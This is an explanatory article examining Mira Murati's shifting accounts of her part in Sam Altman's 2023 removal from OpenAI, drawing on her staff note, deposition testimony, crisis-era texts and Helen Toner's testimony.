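The complaint about India is that Microsoft tested an early chatbot on users there before the DSB had approved it. thezvi says this was GPT-4 in the form of Sydney, the code name for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and that Altman allowed the test. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the matter "just was kind of completely ignored". McCauley heard about the breach from an employee who took her aside as she left the December meeting. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports McCauley's later testimony that Altman was not forthcoming enough for the board's unusual structure to work.

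The Indian test is the more serious failure of the review process, because the public used a product that the DSB had not cleared, whereas GPT-4 Turbo, by Murati's account, did go through the DSB. The Indian test is weaker evidence about Altman's honesty than the other two episodes, because the complaint is that he kept quiet about the breach, and he may have decided that the directors did not need to know or not thought to tell them.

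## How has Murati answered these accounts?

Since March 2024 Murati has consistently said that the directors asked her what she thought of Altman and that she did not want them to dismiss him. Her description of Altman has changed. In 2024 she told OpenAI's staff that she and Altman worked well together, and in 2025 she testified that he had not always been truthful with her. Her messages from November 2023 support her claim that she fought the dismissal, but they also help explain why the directors felt let down.

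### The note to staff in March 2024

Murati first responded on the evening of 7 March 2024, the day the *New York Times* reported on her part in the dismissal. Isaac, a *Times* reporter, wrote that she had posted a note on OpenAI's internal Slack. She also posted it on X.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved in Sam Altman's firing* (2024), Murati wrote that her relationship with Altman was "strong and productive", and that giving him clear feedback was part of it. She said that when the board asked for her views, she told the directors what she had already told him. She said she had never supported what they then did: "I fought the actions aggressively and we all worked to bring Sam back." She also said the newspaper's sources were former directors who wanted to save face by making her a scapegoat.

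The Decoder's headline goes further than Murati's note. She did not deny criticising Altman to the board, but presented it as ordinary feedback and denied wanting him removed.

Her claim that she had only repeated what Altman already knew is partly right, since the 2022 feedback document contains several of the same complaints. But the claim can hardly cover everything she gave Sutskever, who was also a director. For example, she probably didn't tell Altman that Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, or that she was passing on screenshots of Altman's own texts. She may have been thinking only of her conversations with the independent directors. If so, the note was accurate but left out a lot.

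The scapegoat charge is hard to assess because the newspaper did not name its sources. Murati did have reason to object to being treated as the main cause of the dismissal. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes McCauley's deposition, in which she agreed that six matters had contributed to the dismissal. They included Altman's failure to tell the board before ChatGPT's release and his slowness in adding an AI safety expert to the board. Only one of the six, the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo, came from Murati's screenshots. However, McCauley and Toner gave the other reasons under oath, so at least by then neither was trying to attribute the whole decision to Murati.

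### Her deposition

Murati has no known reply to Hagey's book, Hao's book or Sutskever's deposition. She gave her own deposition in 2025, according to Heath, who does not give the day. Her testimony therefore predates the statement she gave *The New Yorker* in April 2026, although most people heard about the testimony only when jurors watched the recording in May.

When a lawyer asked Murati whether, by autumn 2023, she had found Altman candid and truthful with her, she said "Not always", Dupré reports. She agreed that he had undermined her as chief technology officer and set executives against each other. But Peters reports that her criticism was "completely management related", and that she had a very hard job in a complex organisation and wanted Altman to "lead with clarity".

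That is a mild way to describe complaints that included a false statement about a safety review. She may have meant that she had no quarrel with Altman over the dangers of AI, which would fit WilmerHale's finding that concerns about product safety did not cause the dismissal. That interpretation fits less well with the remark in Hao's book that she was not comfortable with Altman leading the company to artificial general intelligence. A person can hold both views, since a manager who misleads colleagues might be a poor choice to run a project that could be dangerous, but she does not connect the two in any of her reported answers.

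She also criticized the directors. According to Khaleej Times, she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She said that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she had worried about it "completely blowing up". Robertson and colleagues report that she said the board had been opaque about the dismissal and had not followed "a process that could be trusted".

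Altman's return did not solve the problems Murati had complained of. In the same testimony, she said that he then put off decisions, avoided controversial ones altogether, and told people what they wanted to hear. She left OpenAI ten months after he came back, and had written her note about a "strong and productive" relationship in the fourth of those months. Either the problems got worse later in 2024 or she described the relationship to her staff more favorably than she saw it. The second would be understandable, because she still worked for Altman and was trying to calm a company that had nearly broken up, but it would make the note weaker evidence of what she thought of him.

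### What she has said in 2026

In April 2026 Murati told *The New Yorker* that the board had sought feedback and that she had shared what she was seeing. "Everything I shared was accurate, and I stand behind all of it," she said. She added that "we need institutions worthy of the power they wield".

This claim goes further than her 2024 note. If "everything" includes what she passed to Sutskever, it covers stories she knew only from other people. One of them has since gained some support, as the same article reports that Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, told colleagues there that Altman "had been lying to us all the time" before his removal. Graham has been milder in public, saying that the firm wanted Altman to choose between it and OpenAI. He told the magazine that "we didn't have the legal power to fire anyone" and could only apply moral pressure. No similar support has emerged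 for the story about Brockman and Stripe. Murati's phrase about sharing what she was "seeing" suggests that she may have meant only what she saw herself.

Murati spoke to Emily Chang at Bloomberg's technology conference in San Francisco on 4 June 2026. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* calls it her first major media appearance in about 18 months. Murati said that her decisions during the crisis had felt clear because she was protecting the mission and the team. She said that with hindsight she would have insisted on learning more, on greater transparency and on a better-planned handover. When Chang asked whether she still trusted Altman, Murati avoided the question and spoke about the lack of structural checks across the industry.

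Reports of the interview differ on what she believed had saved the company. The Next Web reports her saying that OpenAI would have "imploded" without her involvement, and The News International's *Former OpenAI CTO returns after 18 months with warning for AI industry* (2026) gives the same account. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI would have “imploded” without Altman’s 2023 return, ex-CTO Mira Murati says* (2026) attributes the company's survival to Altman's return. The two versions are compatible if she meant that her involvement helped to bring him back.

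Between 2024 and 2026, Murati stopped describing her relationship with Altman as good and began to defend the accuracy of her complaints. She also moved from blaming former directors for the story about her to arguing that no company should depend so much on one person's character. She now runs Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that competes with OpenAI, and three of its early members, including her co-founder Barret Zoph, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. These are reasons to treat her 2026 statements with some caution, but they matter less for her deposition, which she gave under oath before those departures.

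### Her messages during the crisis

Murati's texts support her claim that she worked to reverse the dismissal. Field counts 78 messages between her and Altman over 14 hours, from early evening on Sunday 19 November 2023 to Monday morning. The directors did not want Altman at their meeting that night, so he relied on her for news. At about 2:30 a.m. he asked whether things looked good or bad, and she replied that they were "directionally very bad". She told him the directors wanted a new chief executive other than her in place that night and had chosen a "rando twitch guy", meaning Shear. She hoped Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could "help undo this".

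Altman also asked whether it was time to send the directors a letter from the employees. Murati said it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want his "hand on agi". By then Murati, as interim chief executive, had rehired him, and she told him that D'Angelo knew. An executive quietly on the directors' side would be very unlikely to have sent these messages.

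Between 17 and 20 November, Murati also sent a series of texts to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who did not answer most of them. In one she said she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently referring to a statement in which the board stood by its decision. On Monday morning she told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign" and that Sutskever had signed "our petition". Later that morning she asked Nadella to publicly support the OpenAI team so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who had started his own AI company that year.

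The petition was the employees' letter, in which more than 750 people threatened to resign and join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. The signatories criticised how the directors had removed Altman, and complained that replacing Murati as interim chief executive had been "against the best interests of the company". Murati's name came first, but *The New Yorker* writes that she "eventually" signed, so the names may not be in the order people signed.

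The magazine also reports that Altman told Murati during the crisis that people on his side were "going all out" and looking for damaging material about her and others who had turned against him. This comes from one unnamed person with knowledge of the conversation, and Altman does not recall it. If the account is true, Murati had a personal reason to take his side, and people around Altman already suspected that she had helped the directors. The magazine does not say whether the conversation came before or after she started trying to bring him back. In her reported explanations, Murati talks about the danger to the company and does not mention a threat.

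### Toner's complaint

Toner testified that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the dismissal. She said Murati told the directors that she did not want to be interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" their decision. Toner thought Murati could have done much of this herself by telling her staff that her conversations with the directors had been "a significant factor" in the decision, but said she seemed "totally uninterested" in doing so. Toner also said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* picked this as one of the trial's top quotes.

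By "passive", Toner presumably meant that Murati did nothing to help the directors, which is consistent with the texts. Otherwise it is an odd word for someone who rehired Altman, lobbied Microsoft and signed the employees' letter.

Murati and Toner largely agree about what happened between them. Murati says she pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and Toner says Murati wanted them to legitimise the decision. They disagree about who was supposed to supply the explanation. Toner believed Murati already knew much of it because she had provided it. If Murati saw her complaints as criticism of a difficult manager, she would have assumed that the directors had found something worse and kept waiting to hear what it was. Reid Hoffman, an investor in OpenAI and a Microsoft director, told *The New Yorker* that he too had looked for something worse, such as embezzlement or sexual harassment,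 and found nothing.

### Who approached whom, and what Murati expected

Isaac wrote in March 2024 that Murati had "approached the board with concerns", whereas Murati says the board came to her. Later evidence mostly supports her account. Toner testified that the affair began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman, and in Hagey's account Sutskever then suggested that Toner talk to Murati. It is less clear whether Murati or Sutskever approached the other first. Sutskever testified that a director had asked him for screenshots, so he may well have gone to Murati for them, but she could also have offered them earlier.

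It is less clear what Murati expected the directors to do with her material, and she does not address this in her reported answers. Directors often ask executives about their chief executive, and complaints can lead to a warning or closer supervision. Sutskever thinks he probably showed her his memo, but she texted Altman about the directors' reasons in the early hours of 20 November, and her text suggests that she had not heard their full case before.

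Even so, passing on screenshots of a chief executive's private messages is not a normal part of a performance review. As an experienced executive, Murati must have realised that Altman could lose his job over them, even if she did not expect it within weeks. The directors may also have misread her. According to The Decoder's summary of the *New York Times* report, they feared that Murati and Sutskever would leave because of Altman's behaviour. If they thought she was close to quitting over him, they could naturally have assumed that she would welcome his removal.

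### Whether she could report Altman and still want him back

Someone could consistently think that Altman was a poor and sometimes dishonest manager and that dismissing him overnight would be a disaster. The directors were entitled to an honest answer when they asked about him, and the decision to dismiss him was theirs. Murati had put some of her complaints to Altman in writing a year earlier, so she had not simply gone behind his back.

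She also had good reason to distrust how the directors handled the dismissal. Lopatto, who covered the trial for *The Verge*, reports that Toner testified the directors did not hear Altman's or Brockman's side, consult investors, or pull either man's human resources file. Those files might have helped test Murati's complaint about the meetings that Altman had brought human resources into. According to *The New Yorker*, even Toner came to see the choice as between reversing the dismissal and letting the company fall apart.

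The former directors can accept all of this and still have a serious complaint. They said little in public, partly to protect Murati, and this left her as one of the few people who could have told the staff that the case against Altman included evidence from his own executives. Instead, she signed a letter attacking them. In the texts to Altman that Field quotes, she also presented the reasons for his dismissal as the board's, without mentioning that some had come from her. The collapse she says she was trying to prevent was a real danger, but it came largely from employees' threats to leave, which were made in the letter she had signed.

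Murati could reply that hundreds of people would have threatened to leave whatever she did, and that admitting her part would have cost her the staff's trust just when she was trying to hold the company together. That may be right, but she has not said so publicly. The closest she has come is her remark in June 2026 that she would have pushed for more transparency. Reports of that interview do not make clear whether she meant the directors' transparency or her own.
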